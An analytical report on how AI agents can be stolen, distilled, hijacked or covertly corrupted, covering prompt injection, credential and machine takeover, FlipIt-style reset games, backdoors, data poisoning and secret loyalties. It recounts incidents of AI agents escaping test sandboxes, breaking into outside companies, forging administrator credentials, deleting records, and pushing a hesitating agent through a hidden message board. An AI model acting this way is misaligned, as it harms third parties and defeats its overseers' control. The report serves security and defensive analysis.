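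Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, requires access only to those outputs. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling U.S. models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. To get round bans on Chinese users, the companies allegedly bought access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

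The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it, and say that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But the advisory's summary gives no figure for the savings. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used a group of American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. By their own account, R1 came out in early 2025, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September of that year. DeepSeek might have used those two for later models, but not for the original R1.

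The White House had made a similar accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), a memo from the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection. But according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios also wrote that they could not replicate the full capabilities of the American models this way. A thief who copies the whole weights file can.

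In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), Sokhansanj argues that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is not model theft. The distiller never sees the weights or source code, and it is hard to say what property it has taken. Copyright doesn't fit, because the answers don't contain the model's code and generally have no human author. Patents don't fit either, because learning from the answers doesn't copy a patented method. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. The best counterargument is that thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more than an ordinary customer could. A U.S. appeals court let such a claim proceed against a company that scraped insurance quotes in bulk, but Sokhansanj notes that the case also involved a proprietary database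 and allegations of copied code. Sokhansanj sees a stronger case under anti-hacking law when distillers use false identities to regain access after a provider has cut them off.

Sokhansanj also doubts that anyone knows how much distillation helps. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that MiniMax had made 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek only 150,000, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. These figures give the doubt some support, but they cover only Claude, and the agencies say that DeepSeek used models from several American companies.

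Sokhansanj also wrote in July 2026 that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. That last claim is now harder to support. The September advisory lists the extraction of reasoning among the companies' tactics, and in October *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers at Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning traces between models. The flaw could make distillation cheaper, but its discovery is not evidence that any rival has used it.

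### What is a stolen model worth?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that most of the obvious reasons to steal weights are weak. A thief probably couldn't make money by selling access to the stolen model. Russia, for example, has too few processors to compete with OpenAI on price, and if the stolen model was new, OpenAI could release its own version and undercut the copy. A public service would also expose the thief, because a developer can train its model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any suspicious model. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts the weights would be worth that much to a buyer that could soon get a similar model for free.

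Banerjee also doesn't expect a thief to learn much about AI research from the weights. They reveal the model's architecture, but little about how the developer trained it. A thief could learn more if the model knew its developer's secrets, for instance from internal documents, because the thief could then ask the model about them.

Banerjee thinks the strongest reason for a state to steal weights is to get an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, stealing a model that makes research five times as fast would make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leapfrog ahead. Thiergart and colleagues similarly expect more and more of frontier models' value to come from research inside the company, and less from sales.

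The following numbers for the example are this report's own. Suppose a rival is six months behind the owner, measured at the ordinary pace of research, and the owner then starts using a model that makes its research five times as fast. After six months, the owner has made 30 months' worth of progress and the rival six, so the gap has grown from six months to 30.

| What the rival uses | Rival's progress in six months | Gap afterwards |
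|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | 6 months' worth | 30 months |
| The stolen model, with ample compute | 30 months' worth | 6 months |
| The stolen model, with little compute (2× speed) | 12 months' worth | 24 months |
| A free model that gives 4× speed | 24 months' worth | 12 months |

In this example, theft is very valuable to the rival but doesn't put it ahead of the owner. With the same model and as much compute as the owner, the rival advances at the same rate but stays six months behind in know-how.

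A rival short of compute gains much less, because it needs processors both to run copies of the model and to do the experiments that research requires. The shortage is even more damaging in a direct fight. A thief that can run only 10 copies against the owner's 100 has a tenth of the numbers and, under the square law, 1% of the strength. RAND says that a thief with the weights still needs only the model's architecture and the ability to run the model, and in 2024 it estimated the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, almost anyone could afford to run a few copies, but not a large number.

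The last row of the table covers Banerjee's other doubt, that theft adds little if anyone can download a model that is only slightly worse. In that row, the free model already gives the rival 24 months' worth of progress, so the stolen one adds six, a quarter of what it would add if the rival had nothing comparable. But the free model has to be compared with the owner's best unreleased model. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, free models could catch up with everything on sale while the best model a thief could steal stayed far ahead.

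For some purposes, a few copies are enough. Banerjee notes that a thief could train away the model's safety restrictions and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. An agent that wanted to carry out a single well-planned break-in might not need many copies either. But even for these purposes, the thief gains little if free models can already do the job.

### The Soviet copy of the plutonium bomb

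The Soviet atomic bomb is a useful precedent because the Soviet Union copied an American design and the United States kept the original. In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a close copy. Its physicists had ideas for a better bomb, but its leaders wanted the design that had already worked. Two years later, the physicists tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and considerably more powerful.

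Historians usually estimate the time saved at between one and three years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. One reason the spies didn't save more time is that, besides a design, the project needed uranium and reactors to turn some of it into plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, reportedly thought that about 100 tons of uranium seized in Germany had also saved a year. Similarly, a thief who copies an AI's weights still needs compute to use them.

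The United States still had everything it had built. It had about 170 bombs at the end of 1949 and about 300 a year later, when the Soviet Union had perhaps five. It also had the bombers and overseas bases to use them. But it lost its monopoly much sooner than it expected. In July 1949, the CIA still thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

A stolen bomb design is more like a stolen algorithmic insight than like stolen weights, because the thief still has to build the weapon. Weights need no building, so a thief with spare processors could have copies running within hours or days. Stolen weights could therefore save more time at first, but the benefit would fade sooner. The 1945 bomb design was still worth copying in 1949, whereas a four-year-old AI model would be of little use against a current one.

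### What does the owner lose?

The owner keeps its file, its processors and all its running copies. But the outcome of a conflict depends on how its forces compare with the rival's. In the earlier example, a weaker rival copied the owner's weights, which turned a fight the owner would have won into an even one, although the owner had as many copies as before.

The bomb case is good evidence that a copied design can end an owner's lead early. There is little direct evidence on whether copied AI weights would do the same. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks came from people with legitimate access, not from a rival's break-in, and neither is much evidence of what a theft would do in a close race.

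An owner that doesn't notice the theft also overestimates its lead. It may put off improvements or bargain too hard, as it would after undetected tampering, though here it is wrong about its rival's forces rather than its own. The CIA's estimate shows how large that mistake can be.

The copy may also expose weaknesses in the original. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the model's output, and use this to search for inputs that make it misbehave. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The attack also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights they did not have. An attack developed on an exact copy of the owner's model should carry over more easily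 than one developed on a different model, unless the owner has added filters or trained the model further since the theft.

The most serious indirect loss for deterrence is probably that the thief can use its copy to search for a flaw that the owner's agents share. It can do this on its own machines, where the owner can't see its failed attempts.

A thief can also use the stolen copy to rehearse. To find out whether the owner's agent would give in to a threat, it could make the same threat to the copy 1,000 times, starting afresh each time. If the copy gives in 700 times, the thief can estimate the chance at 70%, give or take about three percentage points. It could then reword the threat and try again.

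The experiments by Rinberg and colleagues offer some support for this idea. Given the same model, text and random seed, a second machine made nearly the same word choices as the first. But a rival would rarely know the seed, and it might not know the agent's instructions or what the agent had seen that day. Without them, it can estimate probabilities but can't predict a particular decision. The 70% would also be wrong if the copy recognized that the situation was staged and so behaved differently. The danger is plausible, but no public case shows a rival using stolen weights in this way.

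Predictability could help the owner. A rival that rehearses an attack 1,000 times and meets retaliation every time has a better reason to hold back than one that must guess. The rehearsals harm the owner only if they reveal hesitation or a way to avoid retaliation.

Impersonation is the use of stolen weights with the least evidence behind it. A stolen copy can write just as the owner's agent would, and it would pass any test that identifies a model by its behaviour, including the secret phrase that Banerjee describes. It might deceive an ally, or one of the owner's other copies, into accepting false information. There seems to be no public record of anyone using stolen weights this way, and a thief can imitate a model's style fairly well without them.

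Guarding against theft also hinders the owner's own work, even if no thief ever succeeds. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow researchers down and make it harder for them to work together. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limits on outgoing data might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. An owner in a close race could lose some of its lead because of such measures.

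An easier way for the owner to protect against impersonation is to stop accepting behaviour as proof of identity. Thiergart and colleagues call for chips that each have a built-in identity and secure storage for secret keys. If the owner's copies had to prove their identity with such keys, a thief who had only the weights could not pass off a stolen copy as one of them. A thief who also got the keys might be able to give orders to the owner's copies.

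## How is a running agent hijacked, and how long can the hijacker keep it?

To hijack a running agent, an attacker has to control the text it reads, the credentials and software used to send it orders, or the machine it runs on. Which of these the attacker controls determines what they gain and what the owner must do to recover the agent.

### Three points of control

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will read and follow them, and doesn't need to break into anything. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks on agents work even if the attacker can only send inputs and watch the outputs. Agents that use a web browser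 are especially exposed because, as Anthropic notes, any page, document or advertisement might contain hostile instructions, and the agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

Prompt injection gives the hijacker whatever powers the agent has for that task, often only until the task ends. The owner can usually recover by closing the session and starting a new one. But *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostile content can get into an agent's long-term memory and cause an unauthorised action much later. In that case the owner has to clean the memory too. The owner also has to block the page or file that carried the injection, or the next copy of the agent that reads it may be hijacked in the same way.

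A hijacker with the right credentials doesn't have to trick the model, because the hijacker's orders look like the owner's. The same is true of a hijacker with control of the software that passes instructions to the model, stores its memories and runs its tools. Either method can give the hijacker control of every copy that uses the same channel. To recover, the owner cancels the stolen credentials and reinstalls the software, which is easy only if the hijacker can't issue new credentials or lock the owner out.

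A hijacker can do the most by taking control of the machine the agent runs on. It can then rewrite the agent's instructions, swap the model for another, or stop the agent and use the processors for its own work. It can also copy the weights if they are stored there, so one break-in can be both a hijacking and a theft. An owner with physical access can disconnect the machine, wipe it and start again, but one that rents its machines needs the cloud company's help.

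### How often does prompt injection work?

How often a hijack succeeds depends heavily on the setting and on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the attacker's methods probably didn't work at all on some of the test tasks.

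Later models did much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's progress has been less even. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded in the chat itself but succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which is how a rival would usually reach an agent.

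Even if the 129 scenarios are typical of what the agent will meet, zero successes in them is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. A determined rival would also look for unusual ones. Suppose 100 copies each read a hostile page and each has a 2% chance of obeying it. If the copies failed independently, the attacker would capture two on average and have an 87% chance of capturing at least one. But copies with the same weights and similar tasks tend to fail together, so the attacker is more likely to capture either none or a great many.

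Published tests don't help much in choosing between those possibilities. Baek and colleagues found that the experiments they reviewed mostly tested attacks on single agents, and fewer studied groups of agents or attacks that persist. Shahriar and colleagues found no defence that had wide coverage, resisted adaptive attackers, scaled easily and had a low cost.

### Takeovers of deployed agents

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. On computers that installed them, the malware looked for AI coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and prompted them to search the owner's files for passwords and keys. The malicious versions were available for about five hours. The attackers hijacked deployed agents on the victims' machines only briefly, and their lasting gain was the stolen data.

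The same month, attackers used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. The tokens gave Drift access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. The attackers could copy the data with the tokens alone, so they did not need to direct the agent. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. After the attackers had been copying data for about ten days, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens, which ended the attackers' access but left them with the data they had copied.

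### What did the AI intruders of 2026 take?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without a person directing them to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards removed. The models escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

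On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. The next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that they were inside for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

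Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to Elastic, a security company, the agents accessed no customer content except test solutions in five datasets. The agents therefore obtained data permanently, but their control of the servers was temporary and shared. To recover, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let a malicious dataset run code, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

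The agents came closer to capturing a unit at Modal, a cloud company. One of them took over a customer's application there, found no useful answers in it and kept it as a base for later attacks. The agent and the customer were then both using the same machine.

The agents in the same incident had also secretly set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and some began to adopt goals they read there. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, and paused. Another then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could manipulate each other. It works much like prompt injection, except that the hostile instructions come from a fellow agent on a channel the receiving agent has come to trust.

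OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it couldn't abort its task.

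In the most damaging of the first three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of customer or other production data. It deleted records as well as copying data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic later reran the model from points in that episode, and it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

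These cases are strong evidence that AI agents can enter other people's systems and gain the kind of access a hijacker needs. They are weaker evidence about a conflict between rivals, because the targets were ordinary companies that weren't expecting an attack, and the Claude models mostly used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The intruders also wanted answers, so they had little reason to keep what they captured.

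They might have been able to keep it for some time. On 27 July, Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations from its first review. The earliest break-in dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### Does a captured unit change sides?

A hijacker that can stop a unit from serving its owner can't necessarily make it serve the hijacker. In the war in Ukraine, for example, Ukrainian forces broadcast false satellite navigation signals at Russia's long-range attack drones, which then miscalculate their position and fly off course. On the night of 25 November 2024, Ukraine's air force counted 188 Russian drones. It reported shooting down 76 and losing track of more than 90 others, and it thought electronic interference had brought down or diverted many of those. Five flew into Belarus, Russia's ally.

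Ukraine's false signals change where a Russian drone goes, but they don't let Ukraine choose a new target accurately or use the drone again. If the drone crashes in an empty field, Russia loses it without Ukraine gaining a drone. By this report's definitions, that is usually destruction, even though the method looks like hijacking. It would count as a transfer if Ukraine could reliably steer the drones into Russian targets. Russia has since fitted many drones with antennas that better reject false signals, which makes even diversion harder.

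A captured machine can also be valuable even if it never fights for its captor. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had misled the drone's navigation system, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later showed its own drones with a very similar shape. The United States lost one aircraft, and Iran's main gain was probably what it learned from the design.

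Hijacking an AI agent transfers a copy to the hijacker only if the hijacker can give it new orders and the copy still has the compute and access to carry them out. A prompt injection that makes an agent abandon its task removes it from its owner's forces for a while. An injection that makes it use its tools for the attacker transfers it, at least until the task ends. If the owner notices and cancels the agent's credentials, the transfer may become only a removal.

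In the earlier calculation under Lanchester's square law, the attacker finished with about 89 units after hijacking 20 copies but only 60 after destroying them. If only five of the 20 hijacked copies work for the attacker, it has 105 units against 80 and finishes with about 68.

### FlipIt: how long can the hijacker stay?

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, model a contest in which two players secretly take a resource from each other. Either player can pay to seize it at any time. A player can't see the other's moves, and finds out who was in control only by making a move of its own. Each player's score is the share of time it holds the resource, minus the average cost of its moves.

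The resource here is one running copy of the agent. The hijacker's move is to break in, and the owner's is to reset the copy, which restarts it and removes any intruder. Each move counts as a loss of some number of days of control, so a break-in that counts as a four-day loss is worthwhile only if it brings the hijacker more than four days of control on average.

Suppose that the owner resets the copy every T days and the hijacker breaks in every S days, where S is at least as long as T. Each side starts at a random point in its cycle. The chance of a break-in between any two resets is T/S. When one happens, it falls halfway between the resets on average, so the hijacker keeps the copy for T/2 days. Its share of the time is therefore T/(2S). If a reset costs c and a break-in costs h, the scores are

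hijacker: T/(2S) − h/S = (T/2 − h)/S

owner: 1 − T/(2S) − c/T

In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its timing. Each break-in brings the hijacker T/2 days of control and costs h. If T is more than 2h, break-ins are profitable and the hijacker will make more of them. If T is less than 2h, they lose money and it will stop. The contest can therefore settle only at T = 2h. The owner's score is highest where its slope with respect to T is zero:

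c/T² − 1/(2S) = 0, so S = T²/(2c) = 2h²/c

Putting these values into T/(2S) shows that the hijacker controls the agent for a fraction c/(2h) of the time. This holds when a break-in costs at least as much as a reset. If a reset costs more, the two sides swap roles in the formulas.

| Cost of a reset | Cost of a break-in | Owner moves every | Hijacker moves every | Hijacker's share of time | Hijacker's score | Owner's score |
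|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 days | 32 days | 1/8 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 days | 2 days | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 days | 8 days | 7/8 | 3/4 | 0 |

With a reset cost of 1 and a break-in cost of 4, the hijacker keeps the copy for four days at a time on average and never for more than eight. It holds the copy for an eighth of the time, but its break-in costs equal its gains. If the costs are reversed, the hijacker recaptures the copy about four days after each reset and keeps it for another 28 days.

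The owner may therefore benefit most from making resets easier. Van Dijk and colleagues saw great promise in virtual machines, which an operator can rebuild from a clean image much faster than a physical computer. AI copies should also be easy to restart. If the owner would give up ten minutes of control to avoid a reset, and the hijacker would give up two hours of control to avoid a break-in, the owner resets every four hours and the hijacker holds the copy only about 4% of the time. But a reset may be much more disruptive if the agent is halfway through a long task and loses its working memory.

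An owner can do even better if it can commit to a reset schedule. In the first row of the table, resetting slightly more often than every eight days would make every break-in unprofitable. A hijacker that believed the owner would keep to this schedule would give up, and the owner's score would rise from 3/4 to almost 7/8. But once the hijacker has gone, the owner is tempted to save money by resetting less often, and if it does, the hijacker has a reason to come back.

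The calculation is too favorable to the owner if the hijacker can tell when a reset happens, and a captured agent that suddenly stops obeying is an obvious sign. The hijacker could break in again straight after each reset and hold the copy for nearly all of the eight days, for effort worth only four days of control. To make this not worthwhile, the owner would have to reset at least every four days. Van Dijk and colleagues show that resetting at random intervals helps against an attacker that learns the time of the last reset only when it makes its next move. It helps much less if the attacker learns of each reset immediately.

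### How many copies does the hijacker need?

A rival may gain little from controlling only one copy. *Threshold FlipThem*, by Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, extends the game to an attacker that must hold at least t resources at once. One example is a group of computers that must agree on a decision. The standard methods for reaching agreement can fail once more than a third of the group is compromised, so for a fleet of 100 copies, t would be 34.

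In the version that best fits an AI fleet, the hijacker captures copies one at a time, while the owner resets the whole fleet at once. Both move at random times, and how long either has waited does not affect how much longer it will wait. Let p be the chance that the next move is a capture rather than a reset. If the hijacker needs t copies, it has enough only when the last t moves were all captures, which is the case for a fraction pᵗ of the time.

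Let a be the cost of capturing one copy and D the cost of resetting the fleet. Leslie and colleagues find the rates at which neither side would gain by moving a little more or less often. At those rates, the owner makes a/D resets for every capture. Writing r for this cost ratio gives p = 1/(1 + r). The hijacker then spends t(1 − p)pᵗ on captures, which leaves it a net gain of

pᵗ × [1 − t(1 − p)]

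This is positive only if t(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, if r < 1/(t − 1). If t is 34, attacking stops being worthwhile once the hijacker gives up more than 1/33, or about 3%, as much to capture one copy as the owner gives up for a full reset. For example, if the owner gives up a day of control for a reset, attacking stops being worthwhile once the hijacker gives up more than about 44 minutes for a capture.

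| Copies the hijacker needs at once | Attacking stops paying when one capture costs more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% of a full reset |
| 11 | 10% |
| 34 | 3% |
| 91 | 1.1% |

The last row is the earlier case of an owner that needs only 10 of its 100 copies to retaliate. To prevent retaliation, a hijacker must hold at least 91 copies at once, which is very hard when it must capture them one by one between resets.

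In this model, a hijacker that attacks holds its 34 copies about 36% of the time just below the 3% limit, but a rational hijacker doesn't attack just above it. Even below the limit, there is a second equilibrium in which the hijacker stays away and the owner resets only occasionally, so the costs alone don't determine whether the hijacker attacks.

Larger fleets aren't necessarily safer, because resetting every copy may cost more. If resetting 100 copies costs 100 times as much as resetting one, the 3% limit means capturing a copy has to cost about three times as much as resetting it. Leslie and colleagues conclude that adding resources reliably protects the owner only if the cost of a full reset grows more slowly than the number of resources. A cloud system might meet that condition, but asking every user to choose a new password probably wouldn't.

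The owner also loses much of its advantage if it can reset only one randomly chosen copy at a time. By Leslie and colleagues' formula, if the owner resets copies as fast as the hijacker attacks them, half the fleet is compromised on average and the hijacker almost always has the 34 copies it needs. If the owner resets copies three times as fast as the hijacker attacks them, the hijacker has 34 only about 3% of the time.

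A hijacker may not have to capture an AI fleet one copy at a time. An attacker that takes the command channel gets all 100 copies at once, and a prompt injection that works on one copy may work on every copy that reads the same page. The threshold then gives no protection, because the hijacker needs only one success. The contest is then the same as in the original FlipIt game.

### When a reset does not restore control

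Both games assume that a reset removes the hijacker completely, so it must repeat the whole break-in to regain control. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows how badly that assumption can fail. Its agents had been using Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, to exchange messages and reach the internet. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped the agents' message board.

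OpenAI dates the completed rebuild to 8 July, the same day that agents regained internet access through the service and created a new message board. Resetting the service had not removed all its flaws, and OpenAI had resumed testing with models that were good at finding them. In FlipIt's terms, the agents countered the owner's laborious move with an easy one. Five days later, agents obtained the key that the service used to sign credentials and forged administrator credentials for themselves, so cancelling stolen credentials would not have been enough to keep them out.

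A reset therefore has to remove the hijacker and close the way in, or the next break-in will take much less effort than the first. It also has to start from clean files, because if the hijacker has altered the stored weights or start-up instructions, each new copy starts out compromised, and resetting more often only adds to the owner's costs.

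## How can an agent be corrupted without its owner noticing?

An attacker that corrupts a model before the owner runs it doesn't have to break into each copy, because the owner itself starts the corrupted copies and gives them credentials. But the change must do enough harm to be worth making and still be hard to notice.

Banerjee and Aarne divide these changes into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less intelligent, less aware of its situation or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve someone else. Sabotage is therefore like hidden destruction, while subversion is closer to hijacking, except that the owner keeps paying for the compute.

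Sabotage is usually easier to spot, since owners regularly test how well their models perform. In the earlier calculation using Lanchester's square law, a fault in all 100 of an owner's copies had to make them 36% less effective to do as much damage as destroying 20. An owner would almost certainly notice a fault that large if it was always active, but might miss a small one. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of its tasks and an attacker lowers this to 78%. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the score typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance, so a two-point drop would be weak evidence of a fault. Banerjee adds that sabotage could harm a model's real work without affecting its benchmark scores, and that even if the scores fell, the owner might struggle to find out why.

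A saboteur that wants to do serious damage unnoticed needs a fault that appears only occasionally, has an innocent explanation, or doesn't show up in the owner's measurements. The Stuxnet sabotage met all three conditions.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. According to the security company Symantec, which analysed the code, the worm made them spin too fast for 15 minutes, waited 27 days, slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes, and waited another 27 days. It interfered with them less than 0.1% of the time. While it did so, it showed the plant's operators normal readings that it had recorded earlier.

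The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The operators could see that machines were breaking, but these centrifuges were unreliable anyway, so Stuxnet's makers only had to hide the cause of the damage. The journalist Kim Zetter writes in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of its centrifuges each year, so about 800 failures in a year would have seemed ordinary.

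The worm stayed hidden until June 2010, when an antivirus company in Belarus found it on a customer's computers in Iran. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium, so the attack delayed the programme but didn't stop it.

An owner of AI agents could be deceived in the same way if it relies on the agents' own reports, or on monitoring software that the attacker can reach. Because a subverted model may have nothing visibly wrong with it, the owner might be in a worse position than Iran, which could at least count its broken centrifuges.

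Banerjee's other historical example is Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. This is more like poisoning a model's training data, because the attacker supplies bad material and the victim builds the fault into its own work. Banerjee also warns that the known cases may be misleading, because nobody hears about the most successful sabotage.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

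The mildest form of subversion is a steady bias, such as sympathy for a particular government. A biased agent could still do harm in a conflict, for example by consistently underestimating a rival's strength when advising its owner. Banerjee and Aarne consider this form the least worrying because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about political subjects. Removing the bias is harder, since developers can't easily trace it to particular documents among trillions of words of training data.

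Outsiders have had little proven success in biasing models. Russia's Pravda network has published millions of articles on about 150 websites, apparently for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles have changed a model's behaviour through training. In a preliminary study Banerjee cites, chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites almost entirely on narrow subjects with few reliable sources.

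A bias is easier to hide when it affects only one subject. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's training data raised its share of negative answers on a chosen subject from 0% to 40%. An evaluator who never asked about that subject would have seen nothing unusual.

A backdoor makes an agent misbehave only when a trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking on the battlefield, and then does not fire. The drone would pass any test that didn't include the marking.

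A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance a particular party's interests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes these loyalties by how broadly they activate, from a single password to every conversation, and by how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. At the narrow end, a secret loyalty is practically a backdoor, such as a model that inserts a particular bug when it sees a particular word. At the broad end, it is more like a human spy, who can recognise an opportunity without a signal or detailed orders.

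A broad loyalty would be especially useful to a rival in a conflict. The rival might be unable to send a trigger once fighting starts, because the owner has cut its agents off from the internet. A broadly loyal agent could work out for itself that the conflict had begun and decide how to help the rival.

Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker might use the same method to install a backdoor or a secret loyalty, and that which one results depends mainly on how capable the model is. They judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but expected this to change soon. Models have improved a great deal since, so their judgment may already be out of date.

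### How often can hidden behaviour appear?

The more often a model misbehaves, the more harm it does and the easier it is to catch. Suppose an owner tests a model on 10,000 tasks before putting it to work on 10 million. Suppose also that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the owner recognises the bad behaviour whenever it appears. The figures below are this report's own.

| How often the behaviour appears | Chance that testing reveals it | Expected harmful actions in use |
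|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 task in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

Banerjee uses a fictional scenario to discuss the trade-off between how much software a backdoor affects and how easy it is to hide. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence poisons a coding agent so that it adds subtle bugs to American software. Because American software is such a common trigger, Banerjee thinks someone would quite plausibly have found the backdoor before the agent's release. A backdoor that responds only to an obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would affect only software that contains the phrase.

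The owner can also discover hidden behaviour after testing. Suppose the owner has a 1% chance of noticing each harmful action. On average, the attacker then gets about 100 harmful actions before the owner notices one. Spacing them out delays detection but doesn't increase that number. Good monitoring can therefore roughly limit the damage from a long campaign of small harms. It does much less against an attacker that needs only one action at a decisive moment.

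An attacker that controls the trigger can largely avoid the trade-off. The behaviour never appears during testing because nobody supplies the trigger, and it can appear in every copy at once when the attacker supplies it. But getting the trigger to the copies is difficult. If 100 copies contain a backdoor and the attacker can reach only 20, the other 80 keep working for the owner.

Banerjee suggests that a trigger could spread by itself. If many agents run on the same model, one triggered agent could pass the phrase to others in ordinary messages, and they could pass it on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already begun to adopt goals they read on a shared message board, so the idea isn't far-fetched. But using a backdoor on a large scale makes it much easier for the owner to find, so the attacker may get only one good chance to use it.

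### Where can the attacker get in?

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller, mostly private datasets to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can poison the data at either stage or tamper with the weights after training.

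| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
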